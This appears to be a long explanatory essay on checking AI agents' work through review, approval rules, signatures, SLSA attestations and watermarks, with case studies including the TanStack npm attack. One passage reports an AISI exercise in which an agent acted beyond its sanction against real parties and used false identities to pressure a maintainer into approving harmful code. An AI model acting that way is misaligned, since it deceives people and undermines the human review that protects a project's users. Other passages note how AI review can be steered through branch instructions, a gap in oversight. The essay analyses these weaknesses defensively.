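Some of these failures involved models from 2025, and newer models may well invent fewer sources. An agent that can search a library catalogue can also check its own references before it finishes. Perhaps an organisation could then issue good drafts without anyone reading them first.

Whether an organisation should issue agents' reports under its name without checking them depends on the quality its readers have come to expect from its staff. If the agents' reports are worse, readers get worse work than they expect from the organisation. A high score on a public benchmark can't show that the reports are good enough, because the organisation's own work may be quite different from the benchmark's tasks.

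The organisation could test whether agents meet the standard it sets for employees by giving them some tasks that its staff have already done and grading the results by hand. An agent that fell short could still write useful first drafts, but somebody would have to vet them.

Some weaknesses are harder to catch than a reference to an article that doesn't exist. An agent might reuse existing ideas, settle for its first attempt or fail to pick out the most important finding, even in a report whose references are all genuine. A reviewer would need to know the field to notice that the main result was in the body of the report but missing from the summary.

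Having a second model review a report may not help much, because language models tend to favour their own output. Removing names and titles from a draft protects against deference to famous authors, but it would not stop an AI reviewer from favouring text like its own. AI reviewers can still be useful for narrower jobs, such as confirming that each cited article exists.

### The failures nobody exposed

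The people who exposed these failures usually had a motive. CorMedix's lawyers were defending their client, and Talmor wanted the court to reject HHS's notices. Journalists and MPs were already arguing about the fan ban when they began to question the police report. Most company reports have no opponent who will check the footnotes closely, so their errors are much less likely to become known.

The kind of error also affects whether it is exposed. An outsider can show that a cited article or football match doesn't exist without the organisation's help. To find Tarn's mistake, an outsider would need its test records, and a customer whose seal failed might blame the installation. Exposed cases will therefore include many invented citations and few misread tables, whichever error is more common.

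Commercial interests add a further bias. GPTZero, which reported many of the errors in publications by KPMG, PwC and Accenture in 2026, sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has little reason to publicise the reports in which it found nothing wrong. Its findings may still be right, and anyone can search for a cited work to see whether it exists.

Counts of known cases can make the smaller of two risks look like the larger. Suppose that 20 reports drafted with AI contain a serious error, and so do 100 reports written without it. If outsiders expose 30% of the faulty AI reports, because invented sources are easy to prove, and 3% of the others, the public hears about six AI failures and three human ones. AI then seems to account for two-thirds of the faulty reports, when it accounts for one-sixth. With different exposure rates, the known cases could make AI look safer than it is.

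An organisation can get a better estimate of its error rate by choosing some of its published reports at random and having somebody vet them. If n reports contain no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. A hundred clean reports would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. To show that its unvetted work meets the 2% error rate its readers have learned to expect, the organisation would need about 150 clean reports in a row.

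## Approval: what it means that agent-written code was merged

The two judges' offices had a review process, but staff could post a ruling that had not gone through it. In many software projects, the platform that hosts the code blocks a merge until someone has recorded an approval, so nobody can skip that step by accident. But the platform can only check that an approval exists, not that the approver read the change. The merge turns a proposed change into the organisation's own code, and users rely on it because of the organisation's name.

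### From proposal to release

Suppose Tarn Valves gives customers a small program that recommends a seal for a given water temperature, and an agent adds the new seal to it. The change goes through six steps:

1. *Pull request.* The agent proposes the change and describes it as "Add new seal, rated to 80 °C". It has again copied the figure from the wrong row.
2. *Automatic tests.* Tarn's system runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The agent also wrote the test for the new seal, so the test expects 80 and passes.
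3. *Review.* An engineer looks at the changed lines. The code is tidy, and she would have to open the test records to see that the figure is wrong.
4. *Approval.* She clicks a button. The click is the same whether she opened the records or only saw that the tests had passed.
5. *Merge.* The platform adds the change to the main version of the program.
6. *Release.* Tarn publishes the new version. Many projects do this automatically after a merge, which makes the approval the last point at which a person could have stopped the error.

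The tests still catch crashes, and older tests show whether the change has broken something that used to work. But they are inadequate here because the agent wrote both the code and the standard for judging it. An AI reviewer without access to the test records would do no better than the engineer, however carefully it read the code.

### Who may approve on GitHub

The person who gave an agent a task is a poor choice as its only reviewer, since she already wants the change and may look mainly at whether it does what she asked. If a project requires approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval of Copilot's pull request doesn't count and another reviewer must approve it. (An earlier version of GitHub's instructions stated more clearly that this applies to whoever asked Copilot for the pull request.)

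This rule protects only projects that require approvals. It also depends on GitHub identifying the work as Copilot's. A developer who runs an agent under her own account can't approve the pull request either, but the colleague who approves it may assume that she has read what she submitted.

An AI review doesn't count as an approval by default. Copilot can review a pull request, usually in less than 30 seconds, but GitHub records the result as a comment. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, still in public preview, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. Administrators have to turn it on, and they can restrict it to certain files. If someone adds commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

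The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent, so in a project that requires one approval, one AI system could apparently write a change and another approve it, while the person who assigned the task merges it unread. Vetting needs a named person responsible for the check, and this process has none. An administrator who turns the setting on for a folder is in effect deciding that nobody needs to read changes to it. That may be sensible for spelling corrections in a help page, but not for the code that checks passwords.

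Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a convenience, because developers can try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review. Administrators who allow AI approvals would do well to exclude the instruction files from them, so that a person has to approve any change to those files.

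GitHub also uses the word "approve" for a decision about running tests. By default, the automatic tests on Copilot's pull requests wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows", because the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. That person is judging whether the code is safe to run, not whether it is correct. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

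### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code review when agents increase the volume of code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

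Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5.

Review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
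|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval from a person | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the shares understate the change. For every 100 pull requests the company used to open, about 11 had no human review. It later opened 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as before. Reviewers also did more work. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. The company had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, and each handled about twice as many pull requests.

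A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a good change may need no comment. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. If reviewers had read the extra code as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on, unless AI reviewers had already caught the faults. AI reviewers may have done so, since they don't get tired and covered far more of the code than before, but He et al. point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

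Pull requests with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers apparently didn't give AI code less scrutiny. They had too much code of every kind to read, so skipping AI-labelled code would not have been enough to avoid unreviewed code.

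### Why few reverts prove little

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests as AI use grew. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it would be hard to conclude more from it.

Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. The wrong temperature in Tarn's program wouldn't cause a crash, and an engineer who found it would probably replace the 80 with a 60, which would count as a bug fix rather than a revert.

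Rapid growth in the number of merged changes also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in April, and always reverts 2% of its changes three months after merging them. In April it reverts 20 changes from January. That is 1% of April's 2,000 changes, so quality seems to have improved even though the company still reverts 2% of what it merges.

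Bug fixes might be a better guide. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. This is weak evidence against the idea that they were fixing faults introduced by AI, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written code.

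### Agents' pull requests in public projects

The company in that study set no limit on spending on AI tools and had a public target, so other organisations may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by a person other than the author, a similar share to early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

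That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than other contributors' work.

Review is rarer on GitHub at large. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones had no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. When people took part, they often gave the agent instructions instead of assessing the code independently. Someone who writes "fix the failing test" has left a comment without judging the rest of the change, so counting human comments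 can exaggerate how much people have checked.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the project's code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests made without AI. It is odd that these contributors got less scrutiny when they know the code least, although they may have been using AI for easier tasks.

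Studies of what happens during review give a less worrying picture. He et al. summarise earlier work as showing that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones but that projects accept fewer of them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company. In both cases, people who review AI code seem to take at least as much trouble over it as over other code, and the bigger problem is how much of it they never review.

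### Signing off in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has an older way of holding people accountable for code. Each *patch* (a proposed change, usually sent by email) needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding the line, that person certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to contribute the code.

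*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The assistant must never send anything itself, and it should state what it could not build or test, because maintainers have been wasting time on untested fixes.

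By signing off on a patch, a person states where the code came from. The Linux kernel's rules separately require review of AI-generated code, but someone can sign off without having reviewed it. Whoever signs off still can't later blame a bot for submitting the patch.

Another line, "Reviewed-by", is closer to an endorsement, because the person it names states that they have done a technical review. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers about a small change to the rules on AI. One of them replied "LGTM" (looks good to me) and added his Reviewed-by line. The patch added only two lines and deleted six, so he had little need to write more. The same reply would be less reassuring for a patch of several thousand lines, but the Reviewed-by line would look the same.

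Corbet's patch concerned a third line, "Assisted-by", which discloses that AI helped with a change. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to name the tool and model. Corbet proposed writing just "LLM" (large language model), because naming products gave their makers free advertising. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting patches.

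By October, the kernel's developers were discussing whether to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming version carried the line, although developers were thought to use AI far more widely. Many contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that clear expectations are worth having even if some people don't meet them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to rules against particular tools and argued that developers should understand their code whatever they use to write it.

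*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) treated the decision to drop the tag as made, but Linuxiac noted a day later that the change had not yet been merged. The kernel's online guidance now has no section on the tag, so the change may since have gone through. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but would prefer to learn it from the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would then have the information when they need it, but people who later read the project's history would not see it.

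Dropping the line probably does little harm, because a missing line never showed that a patch was free of AI. The duty to review and sign still applies.

The kernel project also uses AI to review patches. According to Posch, it runs several advanced models on each patch to filter out nonexistent faults that only one model reports. Comparing models helps less with mistakes they share.

### A record that the rules were met

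A customer who downloads a program can't usually see who approved the code. SLSA, the project whose grades for build systems came up in the TanStack attack, has a separate set of grades that addresses this. Its Source Track, part of version 1.2, relies on *attestations*, which are signed, machine-readable statements about a piece of work. SLSA's *Source* specification defines four levels:

| Level | What the project must do |
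|---|---|
| 1 | Keep its code in a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | Preserve the history and issue attestations about who changed what, and when |
| 3 | Enforce its own technical rules, such as passing certain tests, and record that it did |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

The platform that hosts the code also issues a summary attestation with the level reached, which a customer's software can check before accepting the code. (The list of levels that a summary may contain stops at 3, which looks like an oversight.)

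At Level 4, a "trusted person" has to be human, so if an agent submits a change under its own identity, two people must approve it. If the agent works through a developer's account, the record shows the developer as the submitter, and one colleague's approval is enough. Using a developer's account can therefore reduce the number of people who have to look at the code from two to one, and the attestation would not show that this had happened.

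Projects may also grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot". SLSA's examples are programs that move code between projects and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to third-party components. A robot qualifies only if no one can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A coding agent would probably not qualify, because even if no single person could alter its program, a single person can influence what it does through the text it reads.

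Level 4 also calls for "informed review", but this is a requirement on the platform, which must show reviewers clearly what would change. Nothing in the attestation proves that they looked. Suppose a reviewer who reads a change has a 60% chance of spotting a certain fault. If two people read it independently, the chance that at least one spots the fault is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

If each of them reads only a quarter of the changes they approve, each has a 15% chance of spotting the fault, and together they have

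1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 28%

The customer would receive the same attestation whether or not the reviewer had read the code. Timestamps can sometimes show that the reviewer didn't read it, since nobody can read 2,000 lines in 15 seconds, but a long delay doesn't prove that they read it, because they may have been doing something else.

A Level 4 attestation is still good evidence that two people accepted responsibility for a change, though it is weaker evidence that either of them understood it. An attacker who has stolen one developer's account can't change the code without a second person's agreement. After an accident, investigators can use the record to find out whom to ask. Customers can also refuse code from projects that don't require review.

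### Approval from invented reviewers

In an extreme case, an agent can try to fake support for its code. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran a cyber security exercise with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent proposed harmful code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

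AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It warns that the test conditions were unusual and that it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The agent tried to create authority by making one source look like several independent ones. It was not relying on inherited authority, because the false identities had no organisation behind them whose checks anyone could have taken for granted. But if the maintainer had given in without examining the code, the project's users would have received it under the project's name, and for them it would have inherited the project's authority.

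Rules about who may approve offer some protection. Under SLSA's definitions, people with limited access to a project may comment on a change but may not approve it, so no number of invented supporters could have met the approval requirement. They could still have persuaded someone who was allowed to approve. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Maintainers will find it harder to stay vigilant if, like the reviewers at He's company, they have twice as many pull requests to review.

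## Signing: what a valid signature does and does not show

Digital signatures are a good way to keep out strangers, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has read the signed text. A maintainer who accepted approvals only from people whose keys she knew could have ignored the invented reviewers in AISI's exercise, because none of them had such a key.

### From "signed" to "checked"

A valid signature shows only that someone or something able to use the key signed the exact contents of this file. That could be a thief or a program. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) describes signing as combining integrity, meaning that the file hasn't changed, and authenticity, meaning that it comes from the claimed publisher. A signature shows authenticity only if nobody but the publisher can use the key, because a thief's signature would be just as valid.

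Suppose Tarn Valves signs its memo and a customer verifies the signature. She now knows that a holder of Tarn's private key signed the words "MAX 80". Before she can conclude that Tarn checked the figure, she needs to know three more things:

1. Nobody used the key for anything except its intended purpose.
2. Whoever signed the memo saw the text itself, and not just a file name or a summary.
3. The signature came after a review, and a failed review would have prevented it.

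She can't learn any of this from the signature. The arithmetic gives 19 whether the chief engineer spent an hour with the test records or an agent signed the memo while the engineer was asleep. In ordinary company email, a mail server adds a DKIM signature to whatever it sends. Tarn could promise its customers that it signs only reviewed memos, but they would have to trust that promise or send an auditor to check.

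### GitHub's Verified badge

GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if it can verify the commit's signature. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the badge lets other people be confident that changes "come from a trusted source". "Known source" would be more accurate, because GitHub checks the key and not whether its owner deserves trust.

Even a valid signature does not reliably show who made a commit. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, so the "Verified" badge shows only that somebody was using the account. On a developer's computer, Git can sign every commit automatically, and an agent working there may then sign with the developer's key. Readers would see the agent's commit as the developer's verified work.

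The author of a commit may also be a different person from the committer who signed it. By default, GitHub shows a "Verified" badge if the committer's signature is valid. If a developer turns on "vigilant mode", GitHub marks commits that name them as author but were signed by someone else as only "Partially verified", because the developer may not have agreed to them. It marks unsigned commits in their name "Unverified". This would help a developer whose name an attacker had typed into a harmful commit, if the reviewer looked at the badge.

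### Copilot starts signing

Administrators can require signatures on a branch, which blocks any commit without a valid one. Until 3 April 2026, this rule kept out GitHub's Copilot agent, which couldn't sign its commits. The agent now signs every commit, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, so it can work in projects that have the rule, even if their administrators have changed nothing.

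Whether the team lost anything depends on what it wanted from the rule. Such a rule is usually meant to stop impersonation, and the change helped with that. In safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a blog post from before the change, a developer copied the name and address from one of Copilot's commits into a new commit, which then looked like Copilot's work. Neither the new commit nor Copilot's real ones had a badge. Copilot's real commits now have one, so a reader can tell them from a copy like this.

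The same developer's team had switched off its signing rule to accept Copilot's work, because it judged that code review and other defences mattered more. That was a reasonable choice, but it also meant that people's commits no longer had to be signed. Such teams can now keep the rule and still use the agent.

Other teams may have relied on the rule, perhaps without noticing, to ensure that a person was involved in every commit. It was never reliable for that purpose, because Dependabot could already sign commits, and so could an agent that had the use of a developer's key. Still, the rule did exclude one widely available agent unless somebody deliberately chose to let it in. A team that wants a person to read every change should require human approval, because a commit can satisfy a signing rule without anyone reading it.

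Copilot's signature also reliably records that an agent made the commit, which is hard to establish later. *Agent or Human?* (2026) used 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects to test whether software could recognise agents' commits without the usual clues, such as bot accounts and co-author lines. Given a random pair of commits, one by an agent and one by a human, the best detector identified the agent's up to 86% of the time, mostly because agents wrote longer messages and made larger changes. In the same test, one detector that had not trained on Claude Code's commits scored only 52% on them, barely better than chance.

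### Sigstore and ten-minute certificates

A private key that stays in use for years gives thieves plenty of time to steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service from the open-source world, lets a program sign with a key that exists only briefly. Suppose Tarn publishes its program for choosing seals through a *release pipeline*, an automatic process that tests the code, turns it into a package and publishes it. Signing would work like this:

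1. The pipeline gets an identity token from the platform it runs on. The token is a signed statement of which project and process is running.
2. The pipeline creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to Tarn's pipeline. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
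4. The pipeline signs the package and destroys the private key.
5. The package's hash, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A customer's software can later verify the signature, compare the name in the certificate with the expected one, and use the time in the log to confirm that the pipeline signed within the ten minutes. Tarn has no permanent key to lose, and the log would show any signature that Tarn didn't expect.

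The token is the weak point, because Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Fulcio might issue certificates to an impostor who takes over an identity. The log would contain the evidence, but Sigstore relies on the owners of each identity to watch for misuse. The procedure also has no step where a person looks at the package.

### What Build Levels 2 and 3 require

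A *build* turns source code into the package that people install. SLSA's Source Track deals with how a project changes its code, and its separate Build Track deals with what happens next. The attestation here is a record of the package's *provenance*, which means where it came from and what was done to it. It identifies the platform that built the package, the source code and the build process. SLSA's *Build* page grades how hard the record is to fake:

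| Build level | Main requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects the signing key | Tampering during the build |

"Hosted" means the build runs on a service rather than on somebody's own computer. At Level 2, the platform needs some protection against users who try to falsify the record, but SLSA's specification sets no minimum strength. The protection is meant to deter people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be dismissed.

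Level 3 is much stricter. The build steps that a project defines must have no access to the signing key. One build must not be able to influence another, for example by leaving altered files where the next build will pick them up. Even so, the specification limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", which doesn't include grading the quality of the code.

### The TanStack compromise

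TanStack makes components for web applications, which programmers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Its release pipeline could publish to npm with an identity token instead of a password, and on 11 May 2026 an attacker exploited this. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces an account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day.

That morning, the attacker had opened a pull request. TanStack never merged it, but one of the project's automatic checks ran the proposed code. The code left malicious files in a cache (a store of reusable files) that the release pipeline also used. The attacker then edited the pull request so that it no longer changed anything, and closed it.

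In the evening, a maintainer merged two unrelated changes, and each merge started the pipeline. The pipeline loaded the files from the cache, and the attacker's code took the identity token from the computer's memory. The project's tests failed, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code used the token to publish to npm directly.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm. At least one of the packages had more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Once installed, the malicious code collected passwords and keys, then tried to spread through any other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA, it reached more than 170 packages. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) advised anyone who had installed an affected version that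 day to consider their computer compromised.

One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the incident affected its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

The malicious packages carried valid attestations. These accurately recorded the project, pipeline and branch, because TanStack's real pipeline had been running at the time. A customer who verified the attestations would have had no warning, and might have installed the packages with more confidence than if she hadn't checked.

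An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last ones appeared. TanStack had no alarm of its own and later acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't broken the tests, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA points out that both pipeline runs failed, yet packages were published from them. An alert for that combination would have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

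Other attackers have since released malicious packages with valid attestations. In June, a hijacked pipeline produced valid attestations for 32 Red Hat packages, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026). Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions from August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case in September.

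### Would Level 3 have stopped it?

The claim that TanStack's packages had reached Build Level 3 came partly from the security company StepSecurity, which Infosecurity Magazine cited. SLSA corrected this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attack broke three Level 3 rules: one build altered a cache that another build used, the build steps could access the signing identity, and the attacker's code survived from one build to the next. SLSA concluded that a platform that met the Level 3 requirements would have blocked this route.

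SLSA was defending its own scheme, but its reasoning is easy to follow. If the two processes hadn't shared a cache, the malicious files would not have reached the release pipeline. The conclusion applies only to this route, however. SLSA accepts that its scheme does not address the misconfigured check that ran a stranger's code. Level 3 also wouldn't have helped if the attacker had persuaded a maintainer to merge the malicious code, because the platform would have built what the project asked for.

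A conference presentation, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, suggests testing whether an attacker who fully controls a build could still produce a trusted attestation. The SLSA specification is more lenient. Even at Level 3, it allows the build steps to supply the hash of the finished package, so a build whose own steps have gone wrong can still get a valid attestation for a bad package.

StepSecurity was wrong about the grade, but it correctly pointed out, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, that an attestation identifies the pipeline a package came from and can't show whether that pipeline was doing what its owners wanted.

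### An agent's code in a sound pipeline

The TanStack attack is relevant to agents because a pipeline that signs whatever runs inside it will also sign an agent's unreviewed work. The attack itself wasn't carried out by an agent. The attacker put the name "claude" on the malicious commit, but TanStack found that the address with it was made up and had nothing to do with Anthropic's model.

At Tarn, an agent added the wrong temperature to the program for choosing seals, and an engineer approved the change without opening the test records. Tarn's pipeline would build that program and sign an attestation that correctly lists the project, pipeline and branch. A customer could verify the attestation and still use a seal in water too hot for it.

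Moving to Level 3 wouldn't change this outcome. Better isolation could have prevented the misuse of the pipeline's identity at TanStack, but Tarn's pipeline wasn't misused and did what the company set it up to do. The missing step was a proper review, which has to happen before the build starts.

Agents' mistakes are not as bad as the TanStack attack. That malware was designed to steal passwords, whereas most agents' errors are accidents. Code that reaches a pipeline through a merge has also usually had some kind of approval, and the attacker's code had none. But a plausible wrong number leaves investigators much less to look for than malware does, so it may stay in a signed program for years.

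### The case for signing

Signatures stop many outsiders. For example, Level 2 provenance protects customers from an impostor who uploads a package under a confusingly similar identity, because the impostor can't produce an attestation from the real project's source. Without signatures, customers would have to worry about strangers copying the organisation's name as well as about the organisation's own mistakes.

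A missing attestation can also be a warning. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript component. An upload like this skips the project's pipeline, so it can lack the attestation that the pipeline normally adds. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has had an optional setting that blocks any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version.

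Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured how well the setting works. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single security fix that maintainers had published by hand caused 14 of those blocks. The setting can detect an attack only if earlier versions had an attestation, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in a survey of npm malware. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them, which would have got those releases through.

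Simply waiting did better. In a reconstruction of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. (This works only while somebody else examines new packages during that day.)

*Revocation* is another advantage. If a thief copies Tarn's private key, Tarn can declare the key invalid, and customers' software can reject signatures the thief makes afterwards.

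On GitHub, a commit that was once marked "Verified" keeps its badge after the owner revokes the signing key. This is sensible for the work of an employee who has left, but the badge also stays on anything a thief signed before the owner noticed the theft. GitHub records when it verified each signature, so the owner can find the commits verified during that period.

Sigstore's certificates expire too quickly to need revoking, but a malicious package stays available after its certificate expires. When TanStack's packages were compromised, npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing most of the malicious versions itself because other packages depended on them. It had to wait for npm's security staff to remove them, which left the malware installable for hours longer.

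Signatures are perhaps most useful after something has gone wrong. TanStack's attestations identified the pipeline behind the malicious packages, and the security advisory lists the two runs that produced them. If Tarn discovered that its agent had been misreading tables since March, it could find every memo the agent had signed since then and tell the customers who received them. If the memos were unsigned and came from a shared mailbox, Tarn would have to guess which ones the agent had written.

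### A separate key for reviewed work

A valid signature can show more if the company restricts who may use the key and when. Tarn could keep its ordinary key for sending memos and give its engineers a second key for reviewed memos, stored on a device the agent can't reach. After comparing a memo with the test records, an engineer would use the second key to sign a statement containing the memo's hash, her name and the records she used. The harness would block any safety notice that lacked this statement. If the agent changed the memo after the review, its hash would no longer match the one in the statement.

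This applies the main idea of Level 3 to people's work, since whatever produces the memo cannot access the key used to vouch for it. The engineer's statement is an endorsement that a customer's software can verify.

The invented organisation vets 600 of its 1,000 outputs a year. Suppose that forgers add 250 fakes under its name, and that reviewers carelessly sign 20 of the 400 unvetted outputs.

| What the reader accepts | Vetted | Unvetted | Forged | Share vetted |
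|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything with the organisation's name | 600 | 400 | 250 | 48% |
| Anything with its ordinary signature | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| Only outputs with a reviewer's signature | 600 | 20 | 0 | 97% |

Checking for the ordinary signature excludes all the forgeries but can't separate vetted outputs from unvetted ones, because both carry it. Checking for the reviewer's signature can separate them, as long as reviewers vet outputs before signing them. If they signed half of the unvetted outputs without reading them, the share in the last row would fall to 75%.

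Software publishing has started to move in this direction. After the attack, TanStack listed as a weakness that its pipeline could publish releases without requiring anyone to review them. Under npm's newer *staged publishing*, a maintainer approves each release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and recent versions of pnpm treat this approval as the strongest evidence of a package's origin. A stolen token alone wouldn't be enough to approve a release, but a maintainer who was expecting one could still approve it without inspecting the package.

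## Watermarking and detection: tracing a text to a model

A signature covers one exact file, so it doesn't help once someone copies the text into another document. If an employee at Tarn Valves pastes a chatbot's draft into an email, the mail server signs the email as usual, and the recipient can't tell that a model wrote it. A *watermark* is a pattern in the choice of words that a program with the right secret key can detect. It survives copying because it is part of the text.

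The company that runs the model adds the watermark, and the organisation that issues the text usually isn't involved. Finding a watermark therefore helps to establish whether that model produced the text, but it doesn't identify the issuer or show that anyone checked the contents. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), nobody can trace the company's watermark to a person or organisation, and it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude had drafted Tarn's memo, both the wrong version and the engineer's corrected version could carry the mark.

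### Green and red words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in these draws:

1. The program computes a hash of the token it has just produced.
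2. It uses the hash to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, and the same preceding token always gives the same split.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the new scores into probabilities, draws the next token and starts again.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. Suppose Tarn's agent is equally likely to write "withstands" and "tolerates", and only "tolerates" is green. The watermark raises the probability of "tolerates" from 50% to 88%. If the red word instead starts at 99%, the green alternative rises only from 1% to 7%, so the watermark rarely causes a bad word choice.

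The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists for each token and counts the green ones. In a text of T tokens by someone who doesn't know the lists, about γT should be green. If the detector finds G, it computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Take a memo of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance alone would make about 50 tokens green, but the detector finds 90:

z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

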